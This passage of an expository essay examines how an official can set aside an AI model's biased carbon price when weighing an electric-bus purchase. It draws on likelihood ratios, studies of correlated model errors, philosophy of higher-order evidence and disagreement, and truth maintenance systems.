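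The first-order formula is exact for the buses because the net benefit rises in a straight line with the carbon price. It can be far off when the relationship is curved. For example, $1 million of climate damage 50 years from now counts as about $608,000 today at a time preference rate of 1 percent a year. Using the slope at that point, the formula predicts that raising the rate to 3 percent would reduce this value by $602,000, leaving almost nothing. The correct value at 3 percent is about $228,000. For a premise like this, recalculating the conclusion at several values is safer than relying on the slope.

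When a premise is not a number, a reader can look for the weakest version of it that still supports the conclusion. In a case by Peter Klein, a girl called Virginia hears from her parents that Santa will put presents under the tree on Christmas Eve, and she infers that there will be presents in the morning. Hofmann and Kohl point out that her premise is stronger than her conclusion requires, because the presents in earlier years are reason enough to expect them again, whoever brings them. The same approach works when a model argues for a bus lane from the premise that climate change is the gravest problem the town faces. The argument may require only that cutting emissions does some good, in which case the advice may still be sound even if the model exaggerates the danger. The exaggeration matters if the argument depends on climate change outranking housing and schools.

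### Independent support in numbers

The fuel savings might justify the buses even if the carbon price gave no support for them. In many less clear-cut cases, independent support makes a conclusion more probable but doesn't guarantee it. We can use probability theory to calculate how probable the conclusion is without the biased reason.

Suppose the model tells the town that the state will raise its diesel tax within five years, and gives two reasons. The first is that carbon emissions do so much harm that legislators will have to act, which depends on the biased premise. The second is that a tax bill has already passed one chamber. We can measure the strength of each as evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In this example, the ratio is 4 for the argument from harm and 9 for the bill.

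A reasoner who starts at even odds multiplies by both ratios:

1 × 4 × 9 = 36, so the odds are 36 to 1 and the probability is 36/37, or about 0.97.

Without the biased line, the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 0.90, so the tax rise is still very likely. If the argument from harm had been the only evidence, the odds would have been 4 to 1 and the probability 0.80. Removing it would then have lowered the probability to 0.50, making the tax rise only as likely as not. The same piece of evidence changes the probability by 7 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second.

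Montminy uses a version of the Ford case with this structure. Smith now has two separate sets of reasons for thinking that somebody in the office owns a Ford, one about Nogot and an equally strong one about Havit, who really does own one. Montminy calls a belief essential to a piece of knowledge if simply removing the belief would make the person lose that knowledge. Smith's false belief about Nogot is not essential, because he would still know about Havit's Ford. The likelihood ratios extend this test to cases where removing a belief only weakens the conclusion.

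Removing the biased line may overcorrect. A likelihood ratio of 4 could mean that the model would make the argument from harm 80 percent of the time if a tax rise were coming and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. If the carbon bias raises these figures to 90 and 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5, because the model makes the argument in most cases either way. Combined with the bill, a ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. Without the bill, it gives a probability of 0.60. A town that doesn't know how strong the bias is can still calculate the probability with the line at full strength and with the line removed. With the bill as independent support, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.90, and the difference will seldom matter to a decision. Without the bill, they are 0.80 and 0.50.

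The multiplication is valid only if the two lines are independent: once we know whether the tax rise is coming, knowing one line would not help us predict the other. Suppose the second line had been a forecast by an analyst who had adopted the model's view of the harm from emissions. Both lines would then depend on the same premise, so removing it would remove both, and the probability would drop to 0.50. The original 0.97 would also have been too high, because it counted one consideration twice. The town therefore has to trace where the second line comes from before treating it as independent support.

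### Small biases that multiply

Large errors in a conclusion can come from premises that each look nearly right. The town's figure for the value of avoided carbon is a product of seven numbers:

- 50 buses
- 50,000 km a year for each bus
- 15 years of service
- 0.5 litres of diesel per km
- 2.67 kg of carbon dioxide per litre
- 80 percent of those emissions avoided, since power stations emit some carbon to charge the buses
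- $200 per tonne

The first six factors give about 40,000 tonnes, and multiplying by the price gives $8 million. If each of the seven factors is 10 percent too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.1 to the seventh power, or 1.95. The correct value would be about $4.1 million, and the net benefit would fall from $4 million to $0.1 million. An eighth factor with the same error would reverse the advice. A reviewer who checked each factor separately and accepted any error of up to 10 percent would approve them all.

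The first-order formula adds the percentages and gives 70 percent, well short of the actual 95. It leaves out the way each overestimate also enlarges the others.

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If each of the seven factors were independently as likely to be 10 percent too high as 10 percent too low, some errors would offset others and the product would typically be off by 20 to 30 percent. The product nearly doubles only because all seven errors are in the same direction. In practice nobody gets the number of buses wrong by 10 percent, so a real calculation has fewer factors open to error than this one. Still, a model biased towards electric buses could skew several of the others without giving any figure that looks unreasonable.

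### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

An obvious precaution is to ask for the carbon price many times, or to ask many models, and take the average. This works well against random error. If *b* is the bias that all the answers share, σ² is the variance of the random scatter around it, and *N* is the number of independent answers, the mean squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/N

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that averaging more answers reduces the error from scatter but not the error from bias. Suppose the right price is $160, and the model's answers scatter around $200 with a standard deviation of $50. The root mean squared error is about $64 for a single answer and about $41 for the average of 25. Averaging more answers cannot bring it below the $40 bias.

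Averaging can even make the town more confident in the wrong price than it was after one answer. The average of 25 answers has a standard error of only $10, so the usual 95 percent interval would run from about $180 to $220, and the right price would lie outside it.

In experiments, most of a model's error on a question was shared by all its answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the remainder. The shared error accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in the typical model. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, whereas it would have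 reduced it by 74 to 79 percent if the answers had been unbiased on each question. When the copies instead discussed the question for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93 percent but the shared error stayed the same, so their closer agreement was not a sign of greater accuracy.

Using different models helps a little. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent relative to teams that each used a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models tended to make errors on the same questions and in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not commit to a cause. It could be similar training text, something about the questions, or mistakes in the answer key, although removing the doubtful answers from the key changed little.

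These models had at most 72 billion parameters, but larger ones have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. It also reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By a standard formula, *N* answers whose errors correlate at ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. Three models at 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people at 0.2. So a second model that agrees with the first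 provides much less independent support than a second person would.

Voting has the same problem as averaging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

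If averaging can't remove a shared bias, the town could measure the bias and subtract it, but a correction that is right on average may still leave a particular carbon price far from the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction to questions with known answers. It removed the models' overall bias, but the errors on individual questions remained as large as before.

### Biases that cancel

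Two biases cancel when they push the conclusion in opposite directions by the same amount. In the first-order formula, this means that sensitivity times bias is equal and opposite for the two premises. Suppose the right carbon price is $160 a tonne and the buses would really avoid 50,000 tonnes, so the avoided carbon is worth $8 million. If the model's price is 25 percent too high and its tonnage is 20 percent too low, it still values the avoided carbon at exactly $8 million.

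Ball and Blome-Tillmann describe a case in which a second error accidentally offsets the first. Bill, who lives in Pittsburgh, is going to Toronto in March and reads that the average low there is −5 degrees Celsius. He misremembers the formula for converting to Fahrenheit, makes typing errors on his calculator, and gets 18 degrees. He correctly concludes that he needs his winter coat. With the wrong formula and no typing errors, he would have got 49 degrees and left the coat at home. (The paper gives the correct conversion as 15 degrees. It is actually 23, but Bill needs the coat at either temperature.) Ball and Blome-Tillmann deny that Bill knows he needs his coat, since he could easily have typed the numbers correctly and reached a false conclusion.

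Because biases can cancel, correcting only one of them can move a conclusion further from the truth. If an official learns of the carbon bias and lowers the price to $160 but leaves the tonnage at 40,000, the estimated net benefit drops to $2.4 million. The model's original estimate of $4 million was correct. With larger errors, correcting one could reverse good advice. If the right price were $80 and the right tonnage 100,000, the buses would be worth buying, but correcting only the price would produce an estimated loss of $0.8 million. Known biases are still worth correcting, because the official has no particular reason to expect a hidden error in the other direction.

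There are also reasons to expect biases to reinforce each other. If a model exaggerates the harm of emissions because it favours green technology in general, it could also overstate how long batteries last and how much fuel the buses save, and all of these errors favour the purchase. In addition, all 15 models in the estimation experiments overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically around two million. Every factor in the town's carbon calculation is far below that, so if this pattern held, the model would overestimate them all. The pattern is a weak guide to any one figure, since it explained only about 17 percent of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question.

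Opposite biases in different models can offset each other in an average. For example, averaging the optimistic GPT-5.4-mini with the pessimistic Sonnet from *OptimismBench* would leave a bias of only about 5 points towards optimism. But finding that out required measuring both models, and someone who picked two without measuring them might pick two optimistic ones. In the bus example, the town could run the model's whole calculation on cities that bought electric buses years ago and compare the predicted savings and tonnage with the results. That would show whether the errors in the estimates cancel, at least for cities like those, but the town would still need another source for the price of a tonne of carbon.

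## Setting a biased premise aside when beliefs are entangled

An official who learns that models overestimate the harm of emissions has a reason to distrust the model's carbon price. That reason concerns the reliability of the model's estimates, not emissions themselves. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which should change our confidence in a conclusion because it bears on how well the reasoner is likely to have assessed the ordinary evidence. A standard example is the altitude at which a pilot calculates her fuel, since thin air can impair her reasoning.

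A reasoner can set a suspect premise aside and see what remains. This works well for a single figure, such as a carbon price, but much less well when the bias lies in a whole moral or political outlook, because most of the beliefs the reasoner would use to judge the outlook are part of it.

### Alicia's drug and the hiker's optimism

In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines that Alicia hears from a reliable source that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. Alicia concludes that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. The conclusion follows, and she is 99 percent confident of it. Then she learns that somebody slipped her a drug that distorts this sort of reasoning about birthdays. She has taken the drug before, and when she felt very sure of such conclusions she was wrong 30 percent of the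 time, even while feeling clear-headed. She lowers her confidence to about 70 percent.

Although Alicia's reasoning was flawless, she can't rule out that the drug affected her today by going through the two clues again and getting the same answer, because that would rely on the reasoning she has cause to doubt. Christensen suggests that she think of herself as a measuring instrument and ask how often someone in her condition is right when they are this sure of an answer.

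Christensen's Independence principle generalizes this suggestion. When someone reaches a conclusion and then gets evidence about their own reliability, their final confidence should reflect an independent estimate. That estimate is how confident it would be rational to be if they set aside what their original evidence directly shows about the question, but still took into account that a reasoner with their strengths and weaknesses drew that conclusion from it. Christensen would adopt the estimate as it is, but he writes "reflect" to leave room for views that give it less weight.

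In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues for a rule of this kind. In his example, you and a friend whom you consider an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races. If you could be 70 percent confident in your own call every time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you never learned the official results.

It is still puzzling that a drug should matter at all, since Alicia's clues guarantee her answer. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, approaches the puzzle through two maths tests. In the first, the examiner has placed the right answers at random among options A to E. Option C is 15, and before reading the question a student gives it a probability of 0.2. The student then reads the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and becomes almost certain that the answer is 15. In the second test,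 the student works out 15 and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes people get such questions wrong four times in five. The student's confidence should fall to about 0.2. In both tests, the student has a calculation that proves the answer is 15 and a statistic that would otherwise support 0.2. The calculation overrides the statistic about the options but not the statistic about the drug. Independence explains this difference, because only the drug gives the student a reason not to rely on the calculation.

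Some philosophers reject this. According to *Higher-Order Evidence*, one group holds that the pilot should go on believing she has enough fuel, if her calculation was correct, while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that belief. Another holds that she should dismiss the worry about her reasoning. Either way, it is hard to see how she could responsibly fly a plane full of passengers to Hawaii.

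A town official can mostly stay out of this dispute. The official is reading an instrument's output, and nobody doubts that we should correct for a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy. But a model asked to review its own carbon price is in Alicia's position. If it answers that the price can't be inflated because emissions really do that much harm, it repeats her mistake.

Alicia's drug makes errors more likely but doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. A documented bias is more like another of Christensen's cases, in which a hiker who is hoping for a dry day looks at the weather data and gives rain a probability of 0.5. She then gets good evidence that she tends to be too optimistic about the weather. She should now give rain more than 0.5, so self-doubt doesn't always mean moving towards the middle. How much more depends on how optimistic she tends to be. If it rained on 65 of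 the last 100 days when she gave rain even odds, 0.65 would be sensible.

So the official can't just widen the range around the model's $200 a tonne, since the finding is that models err upwards.

### Setting aside a route of support

Suppose two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Neither may dismiss the other's answer just because it conflicts with their own. But suppose one knows that the other is bad at sums with sevens, and the bill has three sevens on it. That gives the first friend a good reason to favour their own answer, but they could not use it if setting their reasoning aside meant ignoring the figures on the bill. Christensen therefore sets aside one line of reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, and leaves the evidence itself available for other uses.

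Another of his cases shows why this matters. A doctor called Freny orders a blood test and uses the result to rule out two diseases, the first by simple reasoning and the second by complicated statistics. She then learns that somebody has given her a drug that impairs complicated statistical reasoning but not simple reasoning. She should stay confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease, but she should no longer be confident about the second, even though she based both conclusions on the same test result.

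One such figure in the town's calculation is the half litre of diesel that each bus burns per kilometre. It supports the purchase both because the town would no longer pay for the fuel and because it would no longer emit the carbon. The carbon bias casts doubt on the price put on the emissions but not on the fuel savings, so an official who discarded the fuel figure because it appeared in a biased argument would lose good evidence.

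Christensen gets the right result for Freny by setting aside everything the blood test directly shows about either disease, then asking how likely she is to be right given how she reached each conclusion. A competent doctor who rules out a disease by simple reasoning that the drug doesn't affect is usually right, so her confidence about the first disease returns. Because this method doesn't require sorting the evidence into good and bad portions, it is useful when nobody could list all the relevant evidence, as in a dispute about what killed the dinosaurs.

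The method requires her to use facts about her own reasoning, such as which steps were simple. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, explains how she can do this without begging the question. In his example, you work out your share of a bill with pencil and paper, check it several times on a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. Most people think you should barely lower your confidence in $43, but your only ground for doubting your friend seems to be your own answer.

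But you have another reason to trust your own answer over your friend's. Two people who had really checked so carefully would almost never disagree, so probably one of you is joking, drunk or only pretending to calculate, and you can rule these things out better for yourself than for your friend. You could have made this argument before seeing the bill. It relies on the fact that you used a careful method, but it doesn't assume that your reasoning gave the right result. Similarly, an official may trust a carbon price more if the model copied it from a published table than if the model produced it unaided. The official can check whether the model used the table, which is a fact about its method, without deciding how much harm emissions do.

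### Two objections to Independence

Andrew Moon argues in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) that the principle, as Christensen first stated it, has counterexamples. Christensen retells one in which Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Boris then meets Quinn, about whom he knows nothing else, and Quinn says that Peggy is not at the party. Boris concludes from Cho's two claims that Quinn is unreliable about this, and ignores what Quinn says. This seems reasonable, but he has used his belief that Peggy is there to dismiss someone who denies it. Moon would keep the principle but revise it to allow for such cases.

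Christensen replies that Boris can reach the same verdict from facts about his reasoning. A source he knew to be reliable made a claim and warned him that a stranger would be untrustworthy if the claim were true. The stranger then denied the claim. In situations of that kind, the original belief is very likely to be correct, whether or not Peggy is at this party. Christensen admits that Boris's own way of putting it sounds natural, but denies that it is what makes Boris's response rational.

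Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, objects to this kind of reply. In Lord's example, you have moved into a flat at 10 Maple Street and keep getting post for a former tenant called Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there, but you know that only you and your roommate do. Lord accepts that Independence allows you to discount Priscilla's opinion on the grounds that you have more evidence than she has, but objects that it forbids you to cite the evidence itself. Lord imagines a referee who stays silent while you mention that you have more evidence and blows a whistle as soon as you start to list it. That would be bizarre, so Lord concludes that you may cite the evidence if you may cite the fact that you have it.

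Christensen answers with the case of Wendy, a colleague who studies the same weather data as you and whose past forecasts have been as accurate as yours. You predict rain and she doesn't. Suppose the data do support rain. If you could legitimately dismiss Priscilla's opinion by reasoning directly from your evidence, you should be able to dismiss Wendy's in the same way, but you clearly can't. The difference is that you know more than Priscilla but no more than Wendy, and Independence lets you take that into account.

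He also explains why listing the evidence seems legitimate. Suppose your almanac and a friend's disagree about the population of Barcelona, and you know that the publisher of your friend's almanac pays high-school students to collect facts from random Reddit threads. Once you have decided to trust your own almanac for that reason, you can rightly tell your friend that the population is over 1.6 million and that the other book is wrong. Lord's referee should therefore let you list your evidence, provided you already had an independent reason to trust your assessment of it.

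Christensen's argument is stronger here, at least where bias is concerned. A documented bias gives you reason to think that your own reasoning has gone wrong, whereas Priscilla's opinion doesn't, because she hasn't seen inside the flat. Even someone who sides with Lord about the post could agree that a model with a carbon bias can't rule out bias in its price by citing its own assessment of the harm.

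Conciliationism is the view that people should substantially revise their opinions when equally qualified others disagree with them. Lord argues that this view doesn't follow from an independence principle, but doesn't claim to have refuted it. Justin has since defended conciliationism against its critics in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

### Celebrity gossip and the morality of abortion

In all these cases, we have assumed that the reasoner can separate the suspect reasoning from everything else they believe. Elga asks when this is possible. Suppose your opinion of how trustworthy Jennifer Lopez is comes partly from tabloid reports and partly from having met her. We can sensibly ask what you think of her apart from the tabloids, meaning what remains of your present opinion once their influence is removed. This is different from asking what you thought before you read them, since you may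 have read them before you met her. The first question has an answer because the tabloids affect your beliefs about her by a fairly self-contained path.

Arithmetic is similar. If you and a friend get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, you can set your own calculation aside and still judge how likely she is to be right. You can rely on her training and her record on other problems, which don't depend on what the product is.

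Elga contrasts this with the case of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann tries to set aside her reasoning about abortion and ask which of them is more likely to be right. But the two have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights figure prominently in a correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even after setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be mistaken about it, and on Elga's view she doesn't have to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

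One could object that Ann is relying on views that Beth also disputes, and that she ought to treat all the disputed views as one large issue, set them aside, and then ask who is more likely to be right. If she did, she could no longer count Beth's views on souls or infants against her, and it seems she would have to suspend judgment.

Elga replies that after setting aside so much, Ann has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. He compares this to asking what you think of Lopez, setting aside that the Earth exists and that human beings have bodies. That question has no answer, because those beliefs are involved in nearly everything else you think about her. Ann may still have opinions about Beth's ability at mathematics, etiquette and film criticism. But to use them she would need a view about whether people who are good at such things are also good at ethics, and that view is part of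 the outlook she is trying to set aside. Without a definite estimate of Beth's reliability, Ann can't apply the rule, so it doesn't require her to suspend judgment. If the two friends shared most of their political outlook and differed only about abortion and a few closely related questions, Ann would have enough left to judge Beth fairly, and she might well have to give way.

Christensen doubts that Ann would be left with nothing, since she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also notes that the pressure to revise a belief seems to fade gradually as a disagreement widens, whereas Elga's account makes it depend on whether there is a fact about Ann's opinion. Christensen prefers the rule that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think the other person equally likely to be right. That reason usually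 gets weaker as we set more aside. The alternative rule, that we should revise whenever we lack independent reason to trust ourselves, would let a crank who denied nearly everything we believe argue us out of nearly all of it.

### A bias in one estimate

Elga was writing about disagreement between people, but his contrast also applies to biased premises. The carbon price in the town's calculation is like the tabloids because the model uses it in only one line, where it multiplies the price by 40,000 tonnes. Without that line, the official still has $12 million of extra cost and $8 million of operating savings, neither of which depends on the carbon price.

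With the line removed, the remaining figures show a loss of $4 million, but treating that as the result would assume a carbon price of zero, as if emissions did no harm. The official can instead use a price from a source that doesn't share the bias, or correct the model's own price by the size of the bias, if anyone knows it. Until then, the advice to buy the buses and the advice to postpone the library are both unsettled. People often forget to reconsider later conclusions, like the one about the library, after setting aside a premise that supported them.

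Striking out the line is safer for the official than telling the model to ignore its views on carbon. Another of Christensen's drugs affects only one rule of logic, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Before starting Alicia's puzzle, Gabi learns of having taken this drug. If Gabi can reliably solve the puzzle using other rules, there is little to worry about. But if Gabi is likely to slip back into using the affected rule without noticing, an answer reached while trying to avoid it deserves less confidence. Similarly, an instruction to disregard the carbon price works only as well as the model can follow it.

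Even a single estimate can be entangled with a model's other beliefs. It is easier to list what the carbon price affects in the town's calculation than what affected the price. If the model set the price high because of how much it thinks future people matter, and would set other figures high for the same reason, replacing the price alone will not remove the bias.

### A bias in a whole outlook

Now suppose the bias is an entire environmental outlook. A town asks the model what to do with a disused railway yard, and the model recommends a park. The outlook may have influenced how much value the model assigned to a park compared with flats, whether it treated residents' wish to drive as a need or a bad habit, how heavily it weighed the interests of future generations, and which traffic studies it accepted.

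The official could ask the model to set aside one of these judgments, such as the value of the park, and work it out again. But the model would still be reasoning from the rest of the outlook, so it would probably arrive at much the same value. Ann has the same trouble when she sets aside only her view on abortion, because she then reasons from her other moral views and returns to her own side.

Setting aside the whole outlook is no easier. The model would then need another view of how much parks, cars and future people matter, and no view is neutral. Even giving nature no weight is an extreme outlook. The model could use the average citizen's view but, as with the German survey, that view may not be correct. Christensen's preferred rule helps a little. A measured difference between a model and the public is a good independent reason to think that the model's outlook is unusual, but not yet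 that it is mistaken. People face a similar question about their upbringing, which, as Vavova points out, shapes their political convictions without bearing on whether those convictions are true.

The official does have an outlook from which to judge the model's, but this can make matters worse. Like Ann, the official will tend to consider the model reliable where it agrees with them on related questions and unreliable where it differs. Elga considers the objection that his account means listening only to people who already agree with us. He replies that we should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view often requires more deference than most of us show. That is a fair reply about friends who argue, but an official who shares the model's bias will find its advice sensible and see nothing to correct.

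A strong outlook can also distort a reasoner's estimate of how biased they are. In Christensen's example, Isaac is convinced that his president is a habitual liar. He also loathes the president and knows that this may affect his judgment. But the loathing is also likely to make him overestimate his own reliability on the subject and be more suspicious of the motives of anyone who disagrees. Christensen thinks that Isaac should therefore be less confident than if his emotions affected only his opinion of the president. Christensen doesn't know how much less confident, or where the self-doubt would stop, and he regards this as an open problem for his principle.

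Some parts of an outlook can still be checked separately. Whether a new park reduces car traffic is a factual question, and the town can look at places that built one. For the value judgments, the official could write down two or three outlooks that townspeople actually hold, have the model plan the yard under each, and compare the results. If every plan cleans up the contaminated soil and keeps the footpath to the station, those recommendations don't depend on which of these outlooks is right. If only one plan includes the park, the council has to decide how much it wants a park, because every plan assumes some outlook.

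## Records of what rests on what, and how people manage without them

An official who withdraws the model's carbon price also has to reconsider the advice to buy the buses and to postpone the library. Tracking which conclusions depend on a premise is easy when there are only three, but it becomes hard when there are thousands. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers began writing programs to do this, known as truth maintenance systems or reason maintenance systems. Such a program stores a justification for every belief that another program derives, and uses the justifications to work out which other beliefs must be withdrawn when somebody withdraws a premise. People mostly do without such records, and they often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.

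### Doyle's system

Jon Doyle published an influential early version of the truth maintenance system in 1979. As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, a problem solver draws the inferences, and the truth maintenance system records them and tracks which beliefs are currently held. The truth maintenance system has no access to what the beliefs mean, so it treats "buy the buses" as a bare symbol linked to other symbols.

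Each belief has an entry called a node, which is "in" if the system currently accepts the belief and "out" if it doesn't. Marking a node "out" doesn't mean the belief is false.

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a reason as a triple (I, O, c). The system must accept the conclusion c if it accepts every node in the list I and none in the list O. Both lists are empty for a basic premise, and only O is empty for an ordinary inference. The list O allows for defaults. For example, given the reason ({}, {official price}, model's own price), the system accepts the model's own carbon price until somebody enters an official one.

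Suppose the problem solver has recorded the following reasons in the town's case. The one about the builder is new.

- The net benefit is $4 million, because carbon costs $200 a tonne, the buses avoid 40,000 tonnes, they save $8 million in operating costs and they cost $12 million extra.
- Buy the buses, because of the net benefit.
- Postpone the library, because the town is buying the buses and can't afford both.
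- Postpone the library, because the builder is unavailable until next year.
- The battery covers the 220 km route, because of its size and the energy a bus uses per kilometre.

The system handles the withdrawal of the carbon price in four steps:

1. **Record.** It has already stored each reason with links in both directions, so it can get from the carbon price to whatever the problem solver derived from it.
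2. **Retract.** The official removes the reason for accepting $200 a tonne. No other reason supports that figure, so it goes out.
3. **Relabel.** The system follows the links forward and takes out the net benefit, the advice to buy the buses and the advice to postpone the library. It never reaches the battery claim.
4. **Restore.** It checks whether any belief it took out has another reason that still holds. The builder is still unavailable, so the advice to postpone the library comes back in. The net benefit and the advice to buy the buses stay out.

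The system takes everything out before it restores anything because two beliefs can support each other in a circle. Suppose the problem solver had also recorded that there was no problem with the builder, and that the town should buy the buses because postponing the library frees the money. The purchase and the postponement would then justify each other, so a program that checked them one at a time would find a reason for each and keep both. Doyle's system requires a non-circular argument for every accepted belief, so it would remove both.

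This procedure finds the conclusions that depend on the biased carbon price, but it can't tell which of them the bias has changed. At $160 a tonne the town should still buy the buses, but the system withdraws that advice because the only reason it has recorded uses $200. The problem solver has to redo the calculation at $160 and record the result before the system restores the advice. If the official later decides that $200 was right, the system restores the old conclusions from its records without any new arithmetic.

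According to Doyle, an update with ordinary reasons takes at worst a time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs that the reasons mention, and usually much less. In a typical system with defaults, the time can grow exponentially in the worst case, and some sets of defaults have several consistent solutions or none. For instance, no set of beliefs can satisfy the reason "accept this belief unless you accept it".

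De Kleer had a different complaint, that the system holds only one set of beliefs at a time. To compare its plans at $200 and at $80 a tonne, a town would have to switch the whole database from one price to the other and back. This was awkward in Doyle's system because the only direct way to change an assumption was to introduce a contradiction, which nobody could remove afterwards.

### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

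De Kleer's solution was to attach to every belief a list of the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. He calls each set an environment and the whole list the belief's label. These are the labels in the town's case, with a short name for each assumption:

| Conclusion | Sets of assumptions that suffice |
|---|---|
| Net benefit of $4 million | {price, tonnes, savings, cost} |
| Buy the buses | {price, tonnes, savings, cost} |
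| Postpone the library | {price, tonnes, savings, cost, funds} or {builder} |
| The battery covers 220 km | {battery, energy use} |

To find out what survives without the carbon price, the program looks for labels with at least one set that doesn't contain "price". The labels for the library and the battery each have one, but the label for buying the buses doesn't. This check doesn't require the program to follow links or remove anything. If the official wants to withdraw the price for good, the program marks {price} as contradictory and deletes every set that contains "price".

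Suppose the town then learns of a $5 million state grant for electric buses. The grant and the $8 million in savings together exceed the extra cost by $1 million, even if the town puts no value on carbon. The label for buying the buses gains a second set, {savings, cost, grant}, so a reader can see that the advice now has support that doesn't depend on the value of carbon.

A label keeps only sets with no unnecessary members. The program would not add {price, savings, cost, grant}, because the price isn't needed once the grant is there. De Kleer also requires that each set is enough to derive the belief, that no set contains a known contradiction, and that the label leaves out no other way of deriving the belief from the recorded justifications.

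The same program can hold contradictory assumptions at once. The town could enter carbon prices of $200 and $80 and specify that they can't both be right. The program would then store "buy the buses" under one price and "keep the diesel buses" under the other, and would never combine them.

When a new conclusion follows from several beliefs, the program takes one set from each belief's label and merges them, and does this for every possible combination. De Kleer gives an algebraic example with five assumptions, A to E, in which A, B and E together are known to be contradictory. The equation x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. The problem solver infers that y = 0, and there are four ways to merge the sets:

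- {A, B, C}, which stays.
- {A, B, D, E}, which the program drops because it contains the contradictory set {A, B, E}.
- {A, B, C, D}, which it drops because {A, B, C} is already enough.
- {B, C, D, E}, which stays.

Two sets remain here, but labels can grow very quickly. The value of the town's avoided carbon was a product of seven figures. If the town had two independent sources that agreed on each figure, there would be 2⁷ = 128 sets with one source per figure. None of these sets contains another, so the label would have to list all 128. For a calculation with 20 such figures, it would have to list more than a million.

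A program with *n* assumptions can combine them into 2ⁿ different sets. De Kleer thought that this would rarely matter, because it takes some ingenuity to construct a problem that requires the program to consider them all, and he described the system as practical with a thousand assumptions. But Provan (1988) proved that the work of computing labels grows exponentially with the number of assumptions for almost all logical expressions of the relevant kind. Both can be right if the problems engineers give the program are unlike most logical expressions. Later researchers looked for ways to avoid computing every label in full. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving*, for example, describes a version that uses a cost function to limit its search to a manageable number of sets, even on problems whose full labels are exponentially large.

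Withdrawing a justification is also harder than withdrawing an assumption. If the justification had helped to prove that a set of assumptions was contradictory, removing it could make that set usable again, along with larger sets that the program had stopped tracking, and every label might need revision. De Kleer advises attaching an extra assumption to any justification that somebody might later want to withdraw, then contradicting that assumption to withdraw it. This requires deciding in advance which steps are open to doubt. If the problem solver had entered $200 a tonne as a settled fact, no label would include the price, and a search for conclusions that depend on it would find nothing.

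Both programs also rely on the problem solver to report its inferences accurately and in full. If a model's view of emissions influenced its estimate of the battery's range, but the model recorded only the battery's size and the energy use, neither program could find the connection. A record of what follows from the carbon price also wouldn't help much with entangled beliefs, where the same outlook shaped the remaining figures too.

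### Harman's objection

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman objects that people don't keep track of which of their beliefs justify which others. In Doyle's account of the argument, experiments have found that people rarely remember their reasons for a belief and often keep it after the evidence for it has been discredited. Harman also holds that a reasoner should avoid cluttering the mind with trivialities, and a record of where every belief came from would contain many of them.

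Harman held that we can rationally go on accepting something until we have a particular reason to stop, and that forgetting the original evidence is not such a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes a related thesis, that merely believing something gives the belief some justification. One motive for the thesis is that changing beliefs uses limited mental resources.

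This is a plausible account of ordinary life. Most people can't say how they learned that Lisbon is in Portugal, and they would be foolish to give up the belief for that reason. Harman does think we should drop a belief if we come to think our reasons for it were bad. But we can do this only if we remember the reasons. A councillor who remembers that the library has to wait but has forgotten why will see no connection when told that the carbon price was inflated.

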